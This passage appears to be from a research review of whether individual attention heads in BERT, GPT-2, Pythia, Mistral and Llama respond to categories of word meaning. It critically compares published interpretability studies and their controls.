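*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) re-examined these findings on 992 of the same Wikipedia passages. How much a head adds to a token depends on both the attention weight and the length of the vector that the head makes from the attended token. In one head, these vectors ranged in length from 0.96 to 12.66, so the same weight could have thirteen times as much effect on one attended token's contribution as on another's. According to Rogers and colleagues, special tokens appear less important when vector length is taken into account.

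A head's output is a weighted average of value vectors, so it can't be longer than the weighted average of their lengths. This arithmetic appears in *One Token Is Enough* (2026), which concerns a different type of language model. Suppose 90% of the attention from "dog" goes to [SEP], whose value vector has length 0.1, and 10% goes to "guard", whose value vector has length 1. The output has a length of at most 0.19, so the head leaves "dog" almost unchanged.

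An idle state might explain some of the special tokens in McCormick's match lists. If nearly all the attention from "puppy" goes to [CLS], the head's ranking of the words below it matters little.

### Broad attention in the early layers

McCormick tested the word groups on two heads in the first layer, where a ranking may matter less than in higher layers. *What Does BERT Look at?* found that some heads in the lower layers, particularly the first, spread their attention so widely that no word typically receives more than 10%. Their output is roughly an average over the passage. Some other early heads attend mainly to the next or previous token, whatever it is.

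Guan, Leng and Li (2020), in *How Far Does BERT Look At*, found a similar pattern in the larger BERT, which has 384 heads. They grouped the heads by how far away they attend and how much attention they give to special tokens and punctuation. About 26% of the heads, mostly in the earliest layers, had broad attention. When they replaced the attention of all these heads with equal weights, accuracy on a question-answering benchmark fell from 82.85% to 74.68%. Doing the same to heads that attend mainly to nearby words reduced it to 1.27%.

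If a broad head ranks "guard" above "cat" for "dog", the difference might therefore have little effect. Neither study reports whether heads 2 and 3 in layer 0 of McCormick's model are broad, but running BERT on a few hundred passages would show whether they are.

*What Does BERT Look at?* also reports that heads in the same layer tend to distribute their attention similarly. This is compatible with McCormick's results for two heads, whose match lists had no entries in common for the six words he tried on both. Attention in a passage also depends on position and special tokens, which the match lists leave out or cannot show properly, so two broad heads can look nearly identical in running text while preferring quite different words.

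Jang, Byun and Shin (2024), in *A Study on How Attention Scores in the BERT Model are Aware*, tested the grammatical division between content words, such as nouns and verbs, and function words, such as "the" and "of". In BERT models trained further on particular tasks, the first layer and the last three attended most to content words, while layers 2, 4, 8 and 9 (counted from one) attended most to function words. Because Jang and colleagues averaged the twelve heads in each layer, their results don't show which kind of word any single head attends to most.

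### Semantic roles, nouns and negation

Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, looked for relations that combine grammar and meaning. They used FrameNet, a database of situations and their roles, such as the buyer, seller and goods in a commercial transaction. They selected 473 short sentences in which the word that evokes the situation and a word that fills one of its roles are at least two tokens apart. For each head, they took the highest attention weight between the linked words in each sentence, then averaged these weights. Two of the 144 heads stood out, with averages of 0.201 and 0.209.

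In one example with an emotion word, "He was becoming agitated", both heads give high weight to "he" when processing "agitated". This links an emotion to the person who feels it, but it doesn't suggest that either head groups "agitated" with "scared" or "sad".

The evidence for these two heads is also weak. Kovaleva and colleagues report that both averages exceed the 99th percentile for all heads, but if that means the averages of the 144 heads, one or two heads will always exceed it. When they replaced either head's attention with equal weights, accuracy did not fall on any of the language tasks they had fine-tuned BERT for.

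Another of their experiments came closer to testing for a preference, meaning that a head attends to members of a category regardless of which word the attention comes from. They added up the attention that nouns, verbs, pronouns, subjects, objects and negation words received from all the tokens in a passage. After further training on certain tasks, some heads attended more to nouns, direct objects or negation words, but the amounts were negligible compared with the attention to [CLS] and [SEP]. Most of these groups are grammatical. Negation words come closest to a category of meaning, but the list had only 17, including "not", "never" and "nothing".

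*On Commonsense Cues in BERT for Solving Commonsense Tasks* (2020) tested whether attention heads capture the relations between words in a question and the concept that answers it. Some heads captured particular relations, but none did well on all. As with grammar, the heads differed by type of relation rather than by type of word.

### Heads that link synonyms, antonyms and factual pairs

The closest test of word meaning came from Serina, Putelli and colleagues (2023), in *Synonyms, Antonyms and Factual Knowledge in BERT Heads*. In earlier work on medical reports, the group had noticed that some heads linked a word not only with its repetitions but also with related words, such as "left" with "right". They turned this observation into a procedure:

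1. For each token in a sentence, mark every position where the same token occurs with a 1 and every other position with a 0. Measure the distance between these marks and the head's attention weights, and average over all tokens. Serina and colleagues call this the Self Metric. A small distance means that the head attends mainly to the token itself and its repetitions.
2. Rank the 144 heads by the Self Metric and take the top 20.
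3. For each token, sort its attention weights into clusters with Mean Shift, an algorithm that doesn't need a preset number of clusters. Keep the tokens in the cluster with the highest weights. In one example, this linked "Italy" with itself, "Rome" and "country".
4. Check whether these links include known pairs of related words. A pair counts as found if at least one of the chosen heads links it.

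They inserted seven sets of pairs into fixed sentences averaging 14 words. To test categories, for example, they used "As we all know [X] belongs to the bigger category of [Y]". The table gives results for uncased BERT-base, which McCormick also used.

| Pairs | Example | Sentences | Found by the top 20 heads | Found by any of the 144 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | frigid, cold | 250 | 82% | 84% |
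| Antonyms | hot, cold | 250 | 76% | 77% |
| Country and capital | Italy, Rome | 159 | 84% | 85% |
| Place and country | Catalonia, Spain | 95 | 97% | 97% |
| Member and category | champagne, wine | 220 | 75% | 91% |
| Part and whole | Torah, Bible | 260 | 68% | 82% |
| Drug and condition | aspirin, inflammation | 100 | 69% | 87% |

The top 20 heads find almost every synonym, antonym and geography pair that any head finds, but they do less well at linking a member with its category. The gap is larger in the case-sensitive BERT-base, where the top 20 find 52% of the category pairs and all heads together find 91%. Serina and colleagues conclude that BERT handles a country and its capital much like synonyms, whereas heads outside the top 20 must account for many of the category pairs.

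Four heads are in the top five for all seven sets: layer 2, head 6; layer 11, head 8; layer 1, head 11; and layer 10, head 9. These numbers count from zero, whereas Serina and colleagues count from one. They take the agreement across sets as a sign that the same heads handle different kinds of knowledge. But the Self Metric never uses the related pairs, so the agreement shows only that these heads attend to identical tokens in all the sentences. The top heads in the case-sensitive model are completely different, which Serina and colleagues attribute to chance in training.

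The accuracies are hard to interpret without a control. If each of 20 heads linked a word to one random token among the other 15 in its sentence, at least one head would find the right partner about 75% of the time. Real heads don't behave like this, since many attend to special tokens or to the word itself, and even all 144 heads together miss some pairs. Still, pooling 20 heads makes a high score much easier to reach. Serina and colleagues also computed a score that penalises superfluous links, but they report it only as a running total over heads, so we don't know how many synonyms layer 2, head 6 finds by itself.

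The obvious control is to put unrelated words into the same sentences, because heads that link "frigid" and "wooden" in a sentence that presents them as synonyms may be responding to the sentence structure. Serina and colleagues varied the sentences, using 40 pairs for each relation, but every version still stated the relation with a phrase such as "to use a synonym". The top 20 heads of the uncased model found between 80% and 88% of the synonyms. The antonym results for this model are identical in every figure, which looks like a copying error.

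Some independent evidence supports the idea that these heads match words by identity. In layer 2, head 6, McCormick's projection for "couch" returned "couch" and then "sofa". Most tokens in the test sentences occur only once, so a high Self Metric rank could mean that the head attends to a token's own position regardless of the word. McCormick's method leaves out position and still puts "couch" first. Kovaleva and colleagues found two heads, layer 1, head 11 and layer 3, head 0, with high weights between words shared by two sentences. The first is in the top five for all seven sets, and the second for three. BERT models trained further to compare sentences relied on both heads.

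### A noun and the name of its category

Regneri, Abdelhalim and Laue (2024), in *Detecting Conceptual Abstraction in LLMs*, used the kind of control that the synonym study lacks. They wrote sentences that imply category membership, such as "I like ravens and other animals". For one set of controls, they replaced the category with a wrong one ("I like ravens and other people"), and for another, with a second member of the same category ("I like ravens and other crows"). Each of the three sets had 3,425 sentences.

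A simple classifier given the attention between each sentence's two nouns at all 144 heads identified the correct set 75% of the time, against 33% by chance. It separated true categories from wrong ones with 88% accuracy and from other members of the same category with 84% accuracy. BERT's attention as a whole therefore distinguishes a category name from a similar word, at least in such sentences.

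Average attention between the nouns was lower for true categories than for either control. Regneri and colleagues suggest that high attention may reflect surprise at an odd sentence. A head that simply connected words with related meanings would not obviously produce this result. The classifier also combines all the heads and pools all the categories, so it can't show whether one head handles animals differently from tools.

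### Heads that focus on different tokens in each text

*Self-attention vector output similarities reveal how machines pay attention* (December 2025) compared a head's outputs for different tokens instead of measuring the attention between them. A head outputs a vector of 64 numbers for each of 128 tokens. The paper took the dot product of every pair of vectors and examined the highest values.

For each head in the last layer, most of the highest-scoring pairs in a given text share a token, and that token tends to differ between heads. The paper calls this specialisation. In a passage about airport policing, one head paired "war" with "central", "government", "1974" and "act". Another produced pairs such as "police" and "policing", "major" and "minor", and "deployed" and "switched".

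The central token changes from text to text, so this pattern isn't category specialisation. A head that specialised in animals would have to treat them distinctively in every passage that mentions them. Words with different meanings can also have similar outputs. If "dog" and "table" both attend mostly to the same comma, the head will output nearly the same vector for both. Dot products also grow with the length of the vectors, so a token with an unusually long output can appear in many of the highest-scoring pairs without being closely related to any of its partners.

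One head in the last layer, head 8, consistently links identical tokens across the whole passage, such as repeated uses of "airport". It is probably the same head (layer 11, head 8) that ranks near the top of the Self Metric, which adds to the evidence that some heads match repeated words.

The distance in the text between tokens with similar outputs also changes through the model. In the early layers, these tokens are spread widely, with no clear tendency to be close together. In the middle layers, they are almost all close neighbours, and in the last layers they tend to come from the same sentence. These patterns concern position, and the paper does not group the tokens by meaning.

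### Where BERT does group words by category

Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, found many semantic categories by clustering the vectors at each layer. They ran 250,000 news sentences through the case-sensitive BERT-base and kept about 210,000 word occurrences, leaving out function words and very common words. For each layer, they started with every occurrence as its own cluster and repeatedly merged the clusters that stayed most compact when combined, until 1,000 remained.

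Three annotators then examined 279 clusters from the final layer, with the original sentences for context. They judged 243, or 87%, to be meaningful. The annotation produced 174 labels, 152 of which concerned meaning. BERT had separated land animals, sea animals and flying animals, among many other groups. It also placed decimal numbers used as percentages in a different cluster from those used for sums of money.

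The annotators did not examine random clusters for comparison, so some of the 87% may reflect how easily people find patterns. But a cluster of sea animals is clearer evidence of a category than anything in McCormick's animal lists.

Annotating every layer by hand would have taken too much labor, so Dalvi and colleagues used existing dictionaries to compare layers. A cluster matched a dictionary category if at least 90% of the cluster's words belonged to that category. Two of the dictionaries, WordNet and LIWC, group words by meaning; LIWC uses psychological categories such as emotion. Clusters matched these two most often in the embeddings and lower layers, and matches declined after the middle layers. The examples include clusters of emotion words in the second and third layers. By contrast, clusters matched grammatical classes rarely in the lower layers and much more often in the middle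 and upper ones.

Context may explain the decline. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) describes a 2021 test by Garcia that placed "coach", "bus" and "bicycle" in the same sentence about travelling to the airport. If BERT captured synonymy, its vector for "coach" should be closer to the vector for "bus" than to the one for "bicycle". Garcia concluded that BERT does not reliably do this, possibly because the shared context influences the vectors too strongly.

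These clusters don't imply that any head is devoted to a category. Each layer adds the outputs of its heads and its feed-forward block to the vector it receives. If "dog" and "wolf" enter a layer with similar vectors, and all twelve heads add only small amounts of information about nearby words, the two vectors will still be similar when they leave. No head has to create the categories, because the embeddings already contain them.

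When a category becomes clearer at some layer, several heads may each contribute a little, or the feed-forward block may cause most of the change. To connect the category with a particular head, one would have to disable that head and check whether the cluster breaks up. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) likewise argues that attention weights can suggest what a head does, but that establishing it requires an intervention.

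### The strongest case for a category head

The best candidate in BERT is probably layer 2, head 6, which matched "couch" with "sofa". It scores highest on the Self Metric for six of the seven sets of pairs and second highest for the other. Dalvi and colleagues found that words of similar meaning cluster in the lower layers, though they studied the case-sensitive model. A head that compares the vectors of such words for similarity could well attend from "dog" to "wolf".

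Such a head would match words from the same category, but presumably for furniture and emotion words as much as for animals, so it would not specialise in any of them. The evidence that this head links even near-synonyms in running text comes from scores pooled over 20 heads.

None of these studies measured whether a single BERT head attends to one category of meaning differently from others. Regneri and colleagues measured attention between members of the same category, such as "raven" and "crow", but they used deliberately odd sentences and didn't compare categories. Serina and colleagues tested words paired with the names of their categories, not with other members. Kovaleva and colleagues compared classes of words, but almost all of those classes were grammatical.

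The score that Pande and colleagues developed could fill this gap. One would collect ordinary passages that mention at least two different animals, and divide a head's average attention from each animal word to the others by its average attention to all tokens. Nouns of similar frequency at similar distances would provide a baseline, and the calculation would be repeated for furniture and emotion words to compare categories. A head that scored 3 for every category would be matching similar words in general. A head that scored 3 for animals and about 1 for the others would be the first good candidate for an animal head in BERT. The next step would be to disable it and see whether BERT became worse at filling in hidden words in passages about animals.

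## Heads tied to word categories in later language models

In several language models newer than BERT, researchers have found attention heads that mostly promote words of one category, such as months or nationalities. The strongest evidence concerns the value-output half of the head, which determines what the head adds to a token's vector, in the middle and last layers of models that predict the next word. McCormick's lists come from first-layer query-key matrices in BERT, which fills in blanks instead.

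### Rebuilding a head's output from words

Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025), in *Head Pursuit*, describe what a head writes as a sum of word vectors. They began with Mistral-7B, a language model with 32 layers of 32 heads. Mistral predicts the next token by comparing its last vector with an output vector for every token in its vocabulary. The method uses these output vectors as building blocks:

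1. Run the model on many texts, here questions from the trivia collection TriviaQA, and record the vector that each head adds. Average over the tokens of each question, so that every question gives one vector per head.
2. Find the token whose output vector lines up best with the head's vectors across all the questions at once.
3. Work out how much of that token's vector each question needs, and subtract it.
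4. Repeat on the remainder, refitting the amounts for all the tokens chosen so far.

The chosen tokens then describe the head. Basile and colleagues print the first five for four heads:

| Head | Their label | First five tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 18, head 27 | Politics | COVID, Soviet, Obama, Biden, Clinton |
| Layer 24, head 20 | Nationality | British, American, European, German, English |
| Layer 25, head 14 | Months | December, July, April, October, February |
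| Layer 30, head 28 | Numbers | 9, 1, 3, 7, five |

These lists are much cleaner than any McCormick found for BERT, but they are selected examples from 1,024 heads, and they depend on the method. When Basile and colleagues took the top tokens for each question separately and counted which were most frequent, the list for the months head included "Sunday" and "breakfast".

To find heads tied to a category, they restrict the building blocks to a list of words from that category. They rebuild each head's output from those words alone, typically in 50 rounds, and rank the heads by how much of the variation in their output the words account for. For example, suppose the list contains only "May", with the vector (1, 0, 0), and a head's outputs for two questions are (3, 0, 1) and (2, 0, 0). The squares of the numbers in these outputs add up to 14, and "May" accounts for 9 + 4 = 13 of that, or 93%.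 For a head with the outputs (1, 3, 0) and (0, 2, 1), "May" would account for only 1 out of 15, or 7%.

The ranking depends on the quality of the word list. For Google's Gemma3-12B, Basile and colleagues had to drop sentiment words that split into several tokens, because the method would otherwise have picked heads that specialise in writing single letters.

### Inverting the heads for countries, colours and sentiment

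A high rank shows what a head writes, but the model might not use that output. Basile and colleagues therefore reversed the sign of the top heads' outputs and measured how the model's answers changed. As a control, they did the same with ten sets of randomly chosen heads, each with the same number of heads per layer as the top set and none in common with it.

They first tried country names, which are the answers to just over 6% of TriviaQA's test questions. Reversing 8 heads, 0.8% of the total, noticeably reduced Mistral's score on questions whose answer is a country. Its score on the other questions fell more slowly as they reversed more heads. Reversing random heads made no significant difference. Some loss on the other questions is expected, since a question can be about a country without having one as its answer.

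Reversing a head is a stronger intervention than removing it. If the head adds a vector v, removal subtracts v once, while reversal subtracts it twice, leaving −v. A head that normally makes "France" more likely then makes it less likely. The result is good evidence that these heads promote country names, but it doesn't show how much Mistral depends on the heads.

In a further experiment, the researchers had LLaVA-NeXT-7B, a model built on Mistral that can also process images, write captions for photographs. They chose heads using lists of colour words and sentiment words. The table shows how many of these words appeared in the captions, as a percentage of the normal number.

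| Heads reversed | Colour words, selected heads | Colour words, random heads | Sentiment words, selected heads | Sentiment words, random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 27% | 109% | 10% | 110% |
| 16 | 18% | 115% | 10% | 132% |
| 32 | 14% | 121% | 3% | 118% |

Reversing 16 colour heads changed a dachshund's "pink sweater" to a "sweater" in a caption. The captions remained usable. Their similarity to captions written by people stayed above 90% of its normal level, except when 32 colour heads were reversed, which lowered it to 80%. By contrast, multiplying the output of 16 sentiment heads by five produced almost five times as many sentiment words.

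The sentiment result is the closest these studies come to finding an emotion head. The similarity measure may overstate the result a little, because photo captions probably contain few sentiment words, so losing them barely lowers the similarity.

Basile and colleagues also used some words only for testing, a safeguard that McCormick's lists lack. They chose heads in Mistral using one set of offensive words, then counted different offensive words in its replies to two collections of provocative prompts. Reversing 32 heads reduced the count to 72% of normal on one collection and 56% on the other. Reversing 8 heads didn't change the count on the first collection. The heads evidently promote offensive words beyond those used to choose them.

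In image classification, heads chosen for the labels of one digit-recognition task overlapped with those chosen for another, and reversing them also made the model worse at recognising traffic signs, many of which show numbers. Two sets of satellite and aerial images also shared heads. So the heads differ by subject, as they must if they are specialised, but related subjects share some of them.

Each of these interventions changed at least eight heads at once. The evidence that a single head is tied to a category comes from the table of four heads, and Basile and colleagues do not report intervening on any of those heads alone.

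### Heads that name an object's category

Elhelo and Geva worked from the weights alone, as McCormick did, but used the value-output matrix. Their method, MAPS, starts with pairs of tokens that stand in some relation, such as a country and its capital. For a head with value-output matrix W_O W_V,

relation score = share of pairs (s, t) in which t is among the k tokens with the highest (W_O W_V x_s) · u_t

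Here x_s is the vector of the first token and u_t is the output vector of the second. k is 10 for most relations, or 25 in the Llama-3.1 models, whose vocabulary is more than twice as large. If a head turns "France" into a vector whose top ten tokens include "Paris", that pair counts.

Elhelo and Geva count a head as implementing a relation if its score reaches 15%. To check this threshold, they filled matrices with random numbers that had the same mean and spread as the trained weights in each layer. In five of the six models, no random matrix reached 15% on any of the 20 relations. In GPT-2 xl, the largest GPT-2 model, 5 of 1,200 random matrices did, compared with 250 trained heads.

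They present this test as an answer to the worry that high scores merely reflect similar embeddings, but it addresses only part of that worry. A random matrix turns "tiger" into something unrelated to "tiger", so the similarity between "tiger" and "animal" can't raise its score. That similarity could raise the score of a head that simply copies its input, and the right comparison for such a head would be the identity matrix.

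The relation closest to word categories is "object to superclass", with pairs such as "tiger" and "animal" or "carp" and "fish". Elhelo and Geva tested whether the scores from the weights predict what heads do in running text. They gave each model prompts such as "This is a document about" followed by the object, and checked whether each head's output favoured the category name. In Llama-3.1 8B, these results correlated with the scores at 0.74 when the head could attend only to the object, and at 0.73 with normal attention.

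The correlation in Llama-3.1 8B is weaker evidence than it looks. No head in that model passes the threshold for this relation, so the correlation mostly reflects differences between heads that implement the relation only weakly. The evidence is stronger in Pythia 12B, an openly released model with 36 layers of 40 heads, where 19 heads pass, the best one gets 74% of the pairs right, and the correlations are 0.88 and 0.87.

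Elhelo and Geva then removed up to 150 of the highest-scoring heads in Pythia 12B by setting their outputs at the end of the prompt to zero.

| Task in Pythia 12B | Normal accuracy | Relation heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object to superclass | 78% | 39% | 68% |
| Country to capital | 97% | 0% | 95% |

Removing the superclass heads lowered accuracy on unrelated tasks only from 90% to 87%, so these heads matter for naming categories in particular. But the model could still name half of the categories it usually gets right after they were removed, whereas it could no longer name any capitals without the capital heads.

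A superclass head may work across several categories, turning "tiger" into "animal" and "carp" into "fish", rather than being specific to animals. But the list for Pythia has only 46 pairs and a head needs just seven correct to pass, so one that recognised only land animals might also pass. The totals don't distinguish these cases, but a breakdown of the correct pairs by category would.

Heads also often have several functions. Of the heads that passed for at least one relation, 38% in GPT-2 xl and 11% in Llama-3.1 70B passed in more than one of four broad groups (knowledge, language, translation and simple operations such as copying). Elhelo and Geva note that individual heads tend to handle more relations in smaller models. BERT-base is smaller than any model they examined, so its heads might be even less specialised.

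### Fewer readable heads in the early layers

Most of the heads that MAPS identified are in the middle and upper layers. Elhelo and Geva found a similar distribution across layers without choosing relations in advance. For each head in GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B, they took the 30 tokens that the head amplified most and the five best matches for each. They then used GPT-4o to judge whether the matches followed a pattern. It reported a pattern for 60% to 96% of the heads in the middle and upper layers, and for 20% to 60% in the early and last layers. In a check, its answers on whether there was a pattern matched human judgement 80% of the time.

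They suggest that early layers may compute general features for later layers to use, and not yet work in terms of the output vocabulary. This is plausible for a head's output, since many layers still have to process it. It explains McCormick's unreadable lists for BERT's first layer less convincingly, because those lists don't depend on what later layers do. Attention to position is a more likely explanation for them.

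### Gender, places and numbers in GPT-2

Dar and colleagues hand-picked examples of heads whose value-output matrices link words by subject, and listed the 50 highest-scoring token pairs for each. In the medium-sized GPT-2, layer 18, head 1 links "women" and "actresses" with names such as "Marie" and "Anne". Another head in their gender group, from the smallest GPT-2, links "her" with "herself", but also "his" with "himself" and "their" with "themselves". This pattern looks more like grammatical agreement than a category of female words.

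Their geography heads capture two kinds of relation. Layer 16, head 6 of the medium model links members of the same category, such as the cities "Chennai" and "Mumbai" or the states "Queensland" and "Tasmania". Layer 11, head 2 of the smallest model completes names by linking collocates, such as "Saudi" with "Arabia" or "Buenos" with "Aires".

Reading only the top pairs can also make a head look narrower than it is. For one head, nearly all 50 pairs include the token "Whilst", along with British spellings such as "colour" and "organise". The list is mostly evidence about one token, though this may well be a head for British English. Elhelo and Geva criticise the top-pairs approach for this reason.

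In the same paper, Dar and colleagues averaged the embeddings of a few words on a subject and searched the feed-forward layers for matching vectors. They found vectors related to animals, measurements and programming, but none of their example attention heads is about animals.

They also print lists for query-key matrices, which are directly comparable with McCormick's. Most come from heads in later layers, including one that links surnames and parts of surnames, one that links recent years, and one that links legal terms such as "judicial" and "sentencing". One list comes from the first layer of the medium GPT-2 (layer 0, head 9), and its top pairs are all numbers, such as "59" with "27" and "212" with "39".

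This is the clearest same-category match in any first-layer head discussed here. It is more than plain similarity, because the list never pairs a number with itself, although such pairs were eligible. The second number is usually in the twenties or thirties, so the head may favour a particular group of numbers rather than numbers in general. There is also no baseline. If the embeddings of numbers lie close together in GPT-2, as they do in BERT, a head that responds to one number will probably respond to many.

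### "Home" in GPT-2's first layer

When McCormick repeated his test on the small GPT-2, using the sentence "The baseball player hit a home run", the first layer was an exception to the mostly unreadable results. He printed the best matches for "home" at all twelve of its heads, and several make sense. They make more sense alongside where the heads tend to attend in running text:

| Head in layer 0 | Some of the matches for "home" | Where the head mostly attends |
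|---|---|---|
| 0 | pitchers, baseball, Cubs, outfielder | Roughly the last 50 tokens |
| 1 | homes, house, residences | Nearby copies of the same token |
| 2 | stadium, season, England | Roughly the last 50 tokens |
| 4 | sweet, hot, wooden, moving | The last five tokens |
| 7 | smart, nursing, tiny, funeral | The last five tokens |
| 8 | mortgage, investor, buyer | Roughly the last 50 tokens |

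Head 1 matches a word with itself and its close relatives, and in text it finds repetitions. Head 7 lists words that come just before "home" in phrases such as "nursing home" and "funeral home", much like BERT's layer 0, head 2 under the compound reading. The heads that attend more widely list words from one subject, such as baseball or property. No list in the table groups "home" with other kinds of buildings, such as "hotel" or "school".

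McCormick takes these as the words that would attend to "home" when they come later in a text, the reverse of his BERT lists. Head 7 doesn't fit this reading well, because words in GPT-2 can't attend to later words, so "nursing" can't attend to "home" in "nursing home". The list makes better sense if it shows what "home" attends to, as in his BERT code.

He remarks that head 0 puts everything in terms of baseball, but the words he tried came from a sentence about baseball, and "hit", "home" and "run" are all baseball terms. It is unknown whether the head would do the same with "dog" or "justice". He also filters out very common and very rare tokens, which makes the printed results look somewhat more meaningful than the raw ones.

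In the six heads that attend widely (0, 2, 6, 8, 9 and 10), attention fades gradually with distance. How much attention each word gets depends only slightly on the word doing the attending, though this dependence is strongest in heads 0 and 2. Together, the six heads add something close to a running tally of recent words. Neurons in the next feed-forward block can use this tally to detect, for example, religious texts or British as opposed to American writing.

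In this part of GPT-2, a subject such as religion becomes recognisable only after several heads have pooled many words, so no single head has to specialise in it. BERT's first layer also has heads that spread their attention widely, so something similar could happen there, and word lists made from one head at a time would miss it.

### Heads that attend to a disambiguating word

In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) tested whether heads attend from an ambiguous word to the word that settles its meaning. They used sentence pairs such as "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb", and measured how much attention each head gave from "lamb" to the word before it. They tested two small Pythia models, with 14 million and 410 million weights, and used versions saved throughout training to check whether this attention developed at the same time as the models'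 ability to tell the two senses apart.

In the smaller model, the most striking head (layer 2, head 1, counting from zero) gave the disambiguating word 76% of its attention on average, mostly because of the word's position. When Rivière and Trott changed the phrase to "friendly sort of lamb", the head attended to "of" instead. A neighbouring head (layer 2, head 0) still attended to "friendly", but neither head reliably attended to the relevant word when it was a verb.

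The larger model had heads that passed both tests. Three of the six most robust ones are in the first layer, and these three are the best support from another model for McCormick's idea that early heads attend to context that settles a word's meaning. They also show why a plausible match list isn't enough, since "marinated" could rank highly for "lamb" at a head that in practice attends to the previous word.

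Rivière and Trott then disabled the heads by setting their query and key weights to zero. They scored each model by how well the difference between its two vectors for "lamb" predicted people's ratings of how related the two uses are. In the smaller model, disabling the two candidate heads removed a larger share of the original score than disabling other heads in the same layer, by 21 percentage points on average over training. In the larger model, the difference was under one point, and it disappeared in the layer that performed best. The larger model has 384 heads and the smaller one has 24, so its other heads can probably do what the disabled ones did.

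The heads link a noun to its modifier whether the noun names an animal or an atmosphere, so they are not tied to a category of meaning. They may not be specific to ambiguous words either. Rivière and Trott point out that they didn't check whether the same heads attend to "marinated" in "marinated pork", where the noun is unambiguous.

### When the prompt sets the category

Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) provide the most detailed evidence on query-key matching by category in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*. They gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama model a list of items and then asked a question, such as which item was a fruit. At the end of the prompt, certain heads in the middle of the model's 80 layers attended mostly to the fruit.

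Such a head might be a fruit head, or it might look for whatever the question asks for. To find out, they transferred queries between prompts:

1. Run the model on a prompt that asks for a fruit, and save the head's query at the last token.
2. Run it on a different list with a question that asks for a vehicle. The head attends to the vehicle.
3. Run the second prompt again with the saved query in place of the head's own. The head now attends to the fruit in the new list.

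The query therefore carries the category, and the head applies whichever category it receives. Transferring one head's query often didn't change the model's answer because other heads counteracted it, so Sen Sharma and colleagues searched, using only questions about types of object, for a small set of heads that could change the answer together. The table shows how often the transferred queries made the model choose the intended item.

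| What the question asks for | Success rate |
|---|---|
| A type of object | 86% |
| A person's profession | 84% |
| A landmark's country | 58% |
| A person's nationality | 50% |
| A word that rhymes | 4% |

The same heads handle fruits, vehicles and actors, so they are tied to category membership in general rather than to one category. The low result for rhymes shows that they respond to meaning and not to every property a question might specify. This agrees with what Lee and colleagues found in smaller models.

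Transferring the queries had little effect when the question came before the list. Sen Sharma and colleagues found that the model could then mark whether each item matched while processing the list, so it relied less on searching at the end.

McCormick's method would probably miss a head like this. The head computes its query for fruit at the colon that ends the prompt, after dozens of layers have processed the question, so multiplying the stored embedding of a colon by the head's query-key matrix would reveal nothing about fruit.

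### How far this carries over to BERT's early layers

Every finding except the number head in the medium GPT-2 differs from McCormick's test in at least one of three ways: which half of the head it concerns, how deep the head is, and whether it involves a category.

| Heads | Half of the head | Layers | What they respond to or write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months and nationality, Mistral-7B | Value-output | 24 and 25 of 32 | Words of one category |
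| Object to superclass, Pythia 12B | Value-output | Mostly middle and upper | Names of several categories |
| Places, medium GPT-2 | Value-output | 16 of 24 | Places linked with other places |
| Numbers, medium GPT-2 | Query-key | First | Numbers linked with other numbers |
| "Home", small GPT-2 | Query-key | First | Repetitions, phrases and subjects |
| Disambiguating words, Pythia 410M | Query-key | First and several later ones | A noun's modifier |
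| Filter heads, Llama-70B | Query-key | Middle of 80 | Whatever category the prompt specifies |

The value-output results carry over least to BERT. A late head in Mistral can write "December" because the model is about to predict a word, and the head's output soon reaches the comparison with the vocabulary. The output of a head in BERT's first layer has to pass through eleven more layers. BERT's late layers are more promising, since BERT also predicts a word at each [MASK]. One could apply Head Pursuit to the late heads' outputs at those positions, after allowing for the small non-linear network that BERT uses before its predictions. Finding a months head there would be unsurprising and would not be evidence about what layer 0, head 3 does.

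Filter heads can't exist in BERT's first layer in the form that Sen Sharma and colleagues describe. A token's query in layer 0 depends only on that token, its position and its segment, so the rest of the text can't make the query match fruit. If "dog" attends to animals in that layer, the preference has to come from the embedding of "dog" itself. From layer 1 onwards, context could in principle set the category.

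The first-layer findings are the most relevant, even though GPT-2 and Pythia attend only to earlier words and BERT attends in both directions. The disambiguating heads in Pythia make the compound reading of BERT's layer 0, head 2 more plausible, although in BERT such a head could also use words after the noun. The number head in GPT-2 shows that first-layer query-key weights can pair members of one category. McCormick's word groups contained no numbers, so we don't know whether either of his two BERT heads also pairs numbers.
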